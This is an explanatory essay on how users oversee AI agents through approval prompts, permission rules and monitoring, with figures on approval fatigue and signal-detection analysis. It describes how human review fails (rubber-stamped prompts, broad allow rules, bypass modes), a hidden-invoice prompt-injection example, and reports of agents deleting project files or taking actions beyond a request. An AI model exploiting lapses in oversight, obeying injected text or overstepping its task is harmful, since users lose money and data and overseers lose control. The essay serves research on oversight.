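# User oversight of AI agents and the limits of consistent feedback

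## What agents ask of the people who use them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, which is software that produces text in response to text. It carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, email, a web browser or a payment service. A chatbot can explain what to do about an unpaid invoice, while an agent can open the inbox, find the invoice, enter the amount in an accounting program and send the payment. Along the way, the agent may ask the user for permission, a missing fact or a judgment of the result. It may also keep notes about the user that only the user can check.

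Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when it stops at set points until a person makes a decision or supplies information. Vendors rely on this as a safeguard, as do regulators, including the European Union in its AI Act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of auditing, reviewing and double-checking falls almost entirely on users, who are given very few tools for it.

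### The loop and its stopping points

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until it has finished or needs a person. Suppose the owner of a stationery shop gives an agent access to her email, her invoicing program and her suppliers' order pages. She types, "Reorder whatever is running low, and deal with the supplier invoices." The software around the model, known as the harness, passes her text to the model with a list of tools. The model writes a short plan and then a tool call, a structured instruction such as "open the stock list". The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The stock list shows two boxes of envelopes left, so the next call opens the supplier's page, and the one after that fills in the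 order form.

Nothing in this cycle requires a person, so a pause has to come either from a rule in the harness, such as one that no order goes out without confirmation, or from the model, when it produces a question instead of a tool call. The rule applies every time, even when a pause isn't sensible, whereas the model produces a question only if it detects that something is missing. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes both routes and a fixed review process in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly.

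Developers also choose when the agent pauses for the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, lists approval before every potentially consequential action, inspection of results afterwards, and a halt only on particular risk signals, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. If the agent asks after it has already taken an irreversible action, the user is notified but no longer has control over it, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

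### Approving, answering, correcting, curating

The shop's agent has filled in an order for forty boxes of envelopes at $18 a box, but the user normally orders four. Because an order changes something outside the agent's own workspace, the harness holds the tool call and shows an approval request, a message that pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses the proposed action. *Safety and approvals*, a manual page for the French company Mistral's office agent, Work, describes roughly what she would see. Work stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, and it offers three buttons. "Continue" permits this one action. "Decline" cancels it, after which the agent skips the step or asks how to proceed. "Always allow" permits the same function for the rest of the session, so a single tap can remove every later request of that type. She will catch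 the mistake only if the message shows the quantity and she reads it. Approving a general plan would not help here, because "reorder envelopes from the usual supplier" is a good plan and the mistake is in the quantity field.

Later the agent finds two invoices from the same supplier, for the same amount, three days apart. One may be a duplicate, or the shop may have taken two deliveries, and the inbox doesn't show which. The agent has no action for her to approve or refuse yet, so it asks her a question, and her answer becomes part of the model's input for its next step. The answer normally applies only to the rest of that task. Mistral gives everyday examples of such questions, such as whether the user wants one page or a full report, or whether they mean the contract in Notion or in Google Drive.

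Questions of this sort make up much of what an agent needs from people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns (stretches of work between two messages from the user) in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and used a Claude model to classify why the agent had stopped itself. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. The last figure probably understates how often the agent needed approval, because it covers only stops that the model initiated, and the product's default settings at the time also made users approve each action.

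An agent drafts a reply to a customer whose parcel came late, and the owner finds it stiff. She can type "friendlier, and offer free postage", and the agent will redo the draft and usually follow the correction for the rest of the session. She can also rewrite two sentences herself, or press a thumbs-down button, which sends a signal to the developer but leaves the draft unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often evaluate deployed agents by task completion, user disapproval and other traces of behaviour, and that user interactions can be used for further training. Her rewriting may count as such a trace even if she says nothing about it. A rating therefore doesn't improve her draft, but many ratings together may change how later versions treat other people.

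Correction comes after the work, which is too late when an action can't be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old version, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this protection doesn't cover remote systems such as databases. An agent also can't take back an email it has sent.

When a session ends, the agent loses most of what the user told it, except for what is kept in agent memory, the information that an agent stores and brings back in later steps or sessions. Each Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation, but it can draw on a file of standing instructions that the user writes and notes that the model saves by itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever limit comes first, load at the start of every session. Suppose the shop owner let the mistaken order of forty boxes through,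 and the agent noted "usual envelope order: 40 boxes". At the next reorder, the agent starts from that note and treats the mistake as her preference. Memory curation means checking, editing and deleting such entries. The owner may never come across the note in her daily work, so she has to look for it. Curation is the longest-lasting input she gives, because an edit applies to every later session until someone changes the entry again, but it is quite possibly the input she thinks about least.

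### In the loop, or watching it

A user can also supervise an agent without approving its actions, by letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves every consequential action before it runs, from a person on the loop, who watches through alerts or a dashboard and intervenes only on exceptions. If the person does nothing, an agent that needs approval stops, while one that is only being monitored carries on.

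*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of rising agent autonomy. An approver has to respond when the agent can't continue alone, such as when it lacks a password or needs sign-off for an action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Claude Code gives a monitoring user more control than an observer has. The user can halt the agent at once with one key, or type a correction that reaches the model as soon as the running tool calls finish. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability, so the same agent could be set up to ask a shop owner about every order or about none.

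People move from approving towards monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy and some evidence of active monitoring. That is plausible, though a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. Products have moved in the same direction. Current versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a separate model checks most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user.

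This may not apply as well to a shop, because programmers can often undo a bad edit. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, but nearly half of the activity in that sample was software engineering. Its example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most of the stationery shop's work is emails and orders. Mistral warns users that its stop button comes with no guarantee, and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached the external system.

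### One person, two jobs

The owner turned to the agent to get the ordering done, but she also has to inspect its work. Mitchell and colleagues study this double role, in which the user pursues her own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing what it might lead to. The two roles conflict because every time she refuses a step, she delays the result she wanted.

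A trained overseer, whose job is to find faults, has little or no such conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations ensure the person who approves an output does not also benefit from it. They also recommend training, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. A shop with one owner can adopt hardly any of these measures.

She knows that four boxes of envelopes are plenty and that two deliveries really did arrive, which a hired inspector in another city would not. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf: human oversight catches an agent's errors and also supplies it with the user's context, preferences and expertise. But she may be close to helpless against a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions inside content that the agent processes. If hidden text in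 an invoice redirects a payment, the approval request could show a familiar supplier and the right amount, next to an account number she has had no reason to memorise. Results from trained reviewers therefore apply to her only in part, because she may be better than they are at catching a wrong quantity and much worse at catching a forged account.

### Measuring reliability

Reliability, for an agent that works with its user, consists of two quantities: the tasks that get done correctly and the harmful actions that the agent and user together prevent. A user can damage either one. Say the supplier's cut-off for next-day delivery is four o'clock, and the approval request arrives at three while the owner is serving customers. She sees it at five. No harm has come of it, but the task has failed because she was slow. If she had tapped "Continue" at three without reading, the order would have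 gone out on time, for forty boxes. Delay costs completed tasks, and inattention lets harmful actions through. (The separation is not perfectly clean, since forty boxes is also a task done badly.)

Measuring prevention requires two more terms. The detection rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that a reviewer stops. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer stops or that a rule sends to the user unnecessarily. In a made-up example, the agent submits 200 actions to the owner in a month, and ten of them contain a mistake.

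| Proposed action | She stops it | She lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or mistaken | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 7 | 183 | 190 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

Her detection rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. She also raised seven false alarms, a little under 4% of the harmless actions, and each one delayed work that was fine. The share of decisions she got right, 190 out of 200, is a poor measure of her oversight, because a user who approved all 200 requests without reading them would also get 190 right, with a detection rate of zero.

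Approval rates are misleading in a similar way. The owner in the table approves 93% of requests, roughly the rate that Anthropic reports from its own records of permission prompts. That rate is equally consistent with a careful user who has a good agent and with a user who refuses fourteen harmless actions at random and approves all ten mistakes. Anthropic's engineers lean towards the second explanation, because they also found that users pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, which is known as approval fatigue.

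The central problem in asking people to oversee their own agents is that each request uses attention that the next one also needs. The owner has to handle the order, the invoice question, the draft reply and the note in memory in the same few minutes between customers. An extra checkpoint gives her one more chance to catch a mistake, but it can also make her miss others. Suppose it helps her catch one additional mistake a month, but the added reading lowers her detection rate on the other ten from 70% to 50%. She then stops six mistakes instead of seven. Removing checkpoints is also risky, because an agent that never pauses will sometimes act on a wrong guess about what she meant. Anthropic describes the developer's task as a balance between pausing too often and not often enough. That balance depends on how much attention the user has left, so developers can't find it by studying the agent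 alone.

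## Approving an agent's actions

Most of the evidence on how people answer approval requests comes from programmers, who, according to Anthropic, were the first to use agents at scale. A coding agent edits a software project's files and runs commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. To someone who doesn't program, a command that lists a folder's contents looks much like one that erases the folder.

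### From command to standing rule

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The model edits a file and then proposes the command `npm test`, which runs the project's automatic checks. Before running it, the harness compares the command with a list of permission rules. Each rule denies a type of action, allows it, or requires the agent to ask the user first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule. If the programmer has denied every command that begins with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud services, an allow rule for the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

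If no rule matches, whether the agent needs approval depends on the type of action. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a scheme in which the agent can read and search files freely but needs approval to edit a file or run most commands. The harness treats a fixed set of commands as read-only and runs them without asking. `npm test` isn't in that set, so in Manual mode the agent pauses for approval before running it. Manual mode was the default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026.

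The programmer now sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and four options. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs it and creates a standing rule. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and hands later decisions to a separate model, called an automated reviewer. "No" stops the agent's turn unless the programmer attaches a comment. The agent then receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues. Three of the four options let the command run, and refusing usually means typing a comment as well.

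If the programmer picks "don't ask again", the harness writes an allow rule into a settings file in the project. The rule applies to every later session in that project, whereas permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. An asterisk in the rule stands for any further text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with options the programmer has never seen. When the agent has chained several commands, one click can save up to five rules.

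A rule of this kind matches the wording of a command, but the command's effect can change while its wording stays the same. `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists under "test", so if someone later rewrites that script, the old approval covers the new version. Anthropic's documentation gives a more alarming example. `devbox run` starts other programs, so a rule allowing `devbox run *` would also allow `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes everything in the current folder. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, but this doesn't protect the programmer if an approved command later does something different.

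For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about approving agents' actions. Their answers depended on how risky and far-reaching the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Most of these factors can differ from one session to the next, and a standing rule doesn't account for them. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

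### Reading the approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines of work that the agent can present before it starts. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

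That concession matters a great deal, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

share refused = *h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

An approval rate of 97% sets the left side of the equation to 3% but leaves all three quantities on the right unknown. Like the shop owner's 93%, it could come from a careful user or from one who refuses at random.

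The approval rate is an even weaker guide when harmful requests are rare. Suppose five in 1,000 are harmful. If two users treat harmless requests alike, but one catches all five harmful requests and the other catches none, their approval rates will differ by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of the 97% therefore reflects what users do with harmless requests. The rise from 93% could come from declining attention, a better agent or a different mix of users. Each "don't ask again" removes a familiar command from the count, which should leave riskier requests and lower the approval rate, so the rise hints at inattention, though this evidence is weak at best.

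The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that Claude Code's users do turn the agent down fairly often. But a plan gives them more to object to than a command does. A user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different approach or because it leaves out a requirement. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing, a fully attentive user would produce both rejection rates.

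Users' settings are less ambiguous, because they determine which requests a user never sees. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing commands to run without approval. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any program the agent writes. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Almost everyone who had written a rule let the agent run almost anything without approval if the shares are of all active users, but only about a quarter of all active users did if the shares are of those with a rule.

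Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who switched off all checks with people who exempted only a command like `npm test`. A clearer figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't do damage, and some of those sessions may well run in such environments. In the rest, the user can't refuse a harmful action beforehand because they aren't asked to approve it.

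*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study from outside the company, offers some support. It asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new type of permission prompt on them. Three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but they give people's reasons for clicking, which an approval rate can't.

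### One dangerous command

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which requests are harmful, so Anthropic planted harmful requests in a test. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

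The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the remaining numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

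If either the automated reviewer or a tester could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Of more than a thousand commands, that is only six more than the reviewer would have stopped alone. The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall, and at that rate they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the reviewer allowed. They caught six, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the reviewer and the testers tended to miss the same things, which would make a person a poor backup.

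The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed level.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since even the fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have read the prompt, and others may have read it without recognising the danger. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Its 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs throughout, and believed they had checked enough, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had.

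It is unclear how far the 13.6% applies to real users. Anthropic published it in the article announcing that automated review would become the default, and a low score for people supports that decision. The article doesn't list the commands or give a false alarm rate for people or the automated reviewer in this experiment. Without a false alarm rate, the 89% detection rate is incomplete, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has measured the reviewer's false alarms separately, on other data.

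The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm, and they lacked an owner's knowledge of the project. A programmer whose own customer database is at risk would probably do better. But people tend to take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so the result may also overstate how well users review actions. The study would have to be very biased for user approval to be a dependable safeguard, given the result of one in seven.

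The evidence for a decline over a session is weaker. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been unlike the rest. If 30% of testers are careful and stop half of all dangerous commands, while the others stop 3%, together they stop about 17%. If careful testers work slowly and make up only 4% of those who reach 50 prompts, the late rate is about 5%, even though nobody's attention has dropped. Selection this extreme seems unlikely, and earlier research on repeated warnings gives good reason to expect a real decline. But the drop from 17% to 5% shouldn't be read as how much attention one person loses.

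Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, however, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but this possible difference in risk makes it weaker evidence.

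Users who review an agent's actions carefully may still have good reason to continue. In its March article, Anthropic wrote that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action with care. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reports of damaged and deleted files

In the experiment, a mistaken approval had no consequences. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm to someone, and the others describe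 a demonstrated attack or a weakness not yet shown to cause damage.

Zhong and colleagues traced each report to the model, the harness or the user's review, and often to more than one of these. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and user review in 105, a little over a third of the total. Of those 105 reports, 80 involved a user who had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved an approval prompt that didn't contain enough information for a proper decision. Six reports involved both problems.

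Users often first turn on automatic approval to get through one tedious job. Some harnesses have what programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), which allows every action without a prompt, and users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Users can also turn off a single protection for the same reason. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

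Uninformative prompts are a separate problem that closer attention doesn't solve. In one test, Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval request showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to skip future approvals for `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file. Short commands can be just as hard to assess. Approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code `setup.py` contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

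In the reports that made clear when the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed it immediately. This suggests that people find it easier to recognise harm from its effects than to predict it from a command. The 83% is probably too high, since people who never notice a missing file don't report it. Users often noticed too late to undo the damage, as 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved a permanent loss.

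These reports can't establish how often approval fails, because people don't post about the many commands they approve without incident, and products with more users will attract more complaints. The labels also came partly from an AI agent, which classified all 290 reports after the researchers had worked through 100 by hand, although the researchers reviewed the results. The study is better evidence of how approval fails. It partly supports the tester study but also complicates it, because some of the commands that people approve give them almost no information for judging whether to approve.

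### Interrupting instead of approving

A user who turns off manual approval may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that experience doesn't simply make people careless.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes, though. Anthropic used a Claude model to sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% held at every level of experience, the overall rise from 5% of turns to 9% would mean a modest increase in interruptions to correct or inform the agent, from about 1.6% of turns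 to 2.9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same results, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product's settings at the time also steered new users towards approving each action, which gave them less reason to interrupt. Because the study grouped users by experience, it doesn't show whether the people who switched off approval were the same ones who interrupted more.

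Monitoring also requires users to notice problems quickly enough to stop them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder takes far less time, so a user who glances away can miss the only moment when stopping would have helped. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns had reached more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch closely for that long. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes monitoring as fallible too, because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent drifts off course.

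People may also be less involved in more complex tasks. In a sample of actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement when there was none.

Experienced users still oversee agents by interrupting them, but nobody has measured how many harmful actions this prevents. Interrupting may work better than approving each command, especially if approvers stop only one dangerous command in seven.

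### Agents outside programming

No developer appears to have published approval rates for an agent that handles email, purchases or office work, although controls for approving such actions are common. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes settings in the Claude apps that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. For example, a user could let Claude read their calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. It is unknown whether users read these requests more carefully than programmers read the commands they are asked to approve.

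Programmers can usually understand the commands an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic acknowledges that approval may not work for Cowork, its agent for office tasks, because non-technical users shouldn't have to judge such commands, so it relies on a sealed-off environment there instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and deployed agents, reports that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus by default give no context when they ask users whether to allow an action.

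*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulation, the nearest substitute for field data. It recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately stopped about 60% of these overreaching actions, approving 96 of 238 across the group. In another group, where a model reviewed each action, about 54% were stopped.

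People did far better here than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, and roughly as well as the automated review. Several differences could account for this. The prompts described spending money, sending messages and deleting things, which anyone can judge. There were only 18 prompts, so participants never got near the point where Anthropic's testers did worst. More than a third of the actions were outside the request, far more than a real user would see, and participants had judged example actions beforehand, which probably made them more alert. Approving an action outside the request isn't always a mistake, since a user may be glad of something she didn't ask for.

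Yan's result is the more encouraging one for the owner of the stationery shop, but it comes from conditions that make it easier to pay attention. She would face mostly harmless requests, week after week, while serving customers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but the data it had published to support the change came from Claude Code.

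## Why careful review declines with repetition

By her two-hundredth approval request, the owner of the stationery shop might not notice anything wrong with a payment to a forged account. Or she might notice that the account number is unfamiliar and tap "Continue" anyway, because the previous 199 requests were fine. She loses the money either way, but she would need different help in each case. Highlighting new account numbers could fix the first problem, but it would probably not fix the second, because she has already noticed the number.

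Psychologists separate these failures with signal detection theory, which analyses yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory is useful here because fatigue only partly explains careless approval, though people tend to blame it for every kind.

### Two ways to miss a bad action

Suppose each request arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but the amounts overlap, since a legitimate order can look odd and a forged invoice can look ordinary. She refuses when her suspicion passes a certain level, her criterion. Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests are for her:

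d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate has a d′ of zero, no matter how many she refuses.

In the made-up month described earlier, the owner stopped 7 of 10 mistaken actions and 7 of 190 harmless ones. Her d′ was therefore 0.52 + 1.79, or about 2.3. Suppose that a year later she stops only 4 in 10 mistaken actions. Either of two changes could explain the drop.

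| | Mistaken actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 of 10 | 7 of 190 | 2.3 |
| A year later, if she is readier to approve | 4 of 10 | 1 of 190 | 2.3 |
| A year later, if she is worse at telling them apart | 4 of 10 | 7 of 190 | 1.5 |

Her detection rate is the same after either change, so the only way to tell them apart is to count the false alarms. Anthropic didn't report false alarms for the testers who stopped 13.6% of its planted dangerous commands. If those testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused only one harmless command in 1,000, it was about 2.0, not far below the owner's at her best. We can't tell from the published figures whether the testers failed to recognise danger or just very rarely refused anything. The same is true of the drop in detection over a session.

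### When approving more is reasonable

A reviewer who becomes readier to approve isn't necessarily making a mistake. If she wants to keep the total cost of her errors low, she should refuse a request when approving it has the higher expected cost. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful. She should then refuse when the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

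β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The formula assumes that correct decisions have no downside. If 1% of requests are harmful and both errors are equally bad, β is 99, so she should refuse only on overwhelming evidence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to about 1, and she should refuse as soon as what she sees would be more likely if the request were harmful than if it were harmless.

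If an owner with a d′ of 2.3 reviews 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and her suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread for harmful and harmless requests, she would stop two of the ten harmful actions and about one harmless one at a β of 99. At a β of 1, she would stop nine of the ten, along with more than 120 harmless actions. A detection rate of 20% can therefore be the best available result when missed harmful actions do little damage, but disastrous when one of them empties the shop's bank account.

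Several causes, with different triggers, can push a reviewer towards approval. This table shows their most likely effects, but most of them can also do some of the other kind of damage.

| Cause | What sets it off | Likeliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Harmful actions hardly ever appear | Readier to approve |
| Habituation | Similar requests repeat without consequence | Looks less closely, so lower sensitivity |
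| Automation bias | Trust in the agent, even at the first request | Readier to approve, and less independent checking |
| Competing goals | A refusal delays something the user wants | Readier to approve |
| Vigilance decline | A long stretch of monitoring | Either |
| Skill loss | Months of leaving the work to the agent | Lower sensitivity |

### Looking for something rare

The evidence on rarity is the strongest, although it comes from people searching pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, other researchers have since found the effect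 in searches of luggage scans, mammograms and road scenes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

Most of this effect is a shift in criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that no target was present, compared with when about half of the displays had one. Their sensitivity hardly differed (0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The 1.8 is probably too high, since shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. Even a much smaller shift would be consistent with people still being able to tell targets from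 distractors but needing more evidence before they report one.

They also give up sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which a searcher has a second threshold, for how long to look before deciding that there is nothing to find. Reviewing an approval request doesn't require the same kind of visual search, but a user can also stop reading early. The shop owner might check the supplier's name and the total, then tap "Continue" before reaching the account number.

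The rarity of harmful actions may explain part of the gap between Yan's simulation and Anthropic's experiment. In the simulation, 7 of 18 actions were out of bounds, so the best threshold for flagging an action (β) was about 1.6 if both kinds of error were equally serious. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in what could be dozens of prompts, so their best β would have been many times higher. The two groups could have been equally good at recognising harm and still scored very differently.

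People miss very rare targets even more often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a phone game in which players inspect X-rays of luggage. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This is a serious problem for the shop owner, because wrong quantities turn up now and then but a forged account might appear only once in several years. She could have a respectable detection rate overall and still miss nearly every attack.

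Feedback after each decision also matters. In the pooled studies, the criterion shifted further when searchers found out after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen their idea of what counts as a target. An agent's user gets lopsided feedback. The envelopes arrive, which confirms that she was right to approve, but a forged payment looks just as successful until the real supplier complains. I expect this is closer to the conditions that make people readier to approve, though nobody seems to have tested it with agents.

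### Warnings and alerts that repeat

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that repeats without consequence. A habituated reviewer stops reading requests, whereas one affected by rarity may still read every one. The largest field evidence on repeated warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing.

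Most people heeded most of the browser security warnings. They clicked through 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 9% of its warnings about phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). In Chrome, the figures were 23% and 18%. But users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, compared with 33% in Firefox.

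Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, but many certificate warnings came from misconfigured sites. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning at every visit, while Firefox remembered exceptions by default. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the repetition tired people, but they also give other possible reasons. One is that Chrome blocked some important sites and so never counted those decisions. This could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point difference between the browsers.

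In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 82% of the warnings for this error, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings. Users clicked through 57% of those and took longer, with half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the study didn't follow individuals as they saw more warnings.

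Browser warnings use nearly the same text each time, while an agent's requests vary, which might slow habituation. More importantly, a browser warning advises against something the user is doing, while an agent proposes something the user asked for. A person who always goes along with the computer would heed every browser warning and approve every agent request, so the low click-through rates for browser warnings are weak reassurance about agents.

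The browser study is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's experiment. Laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, well above the 33% in the field. In one of them, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have felt the same.

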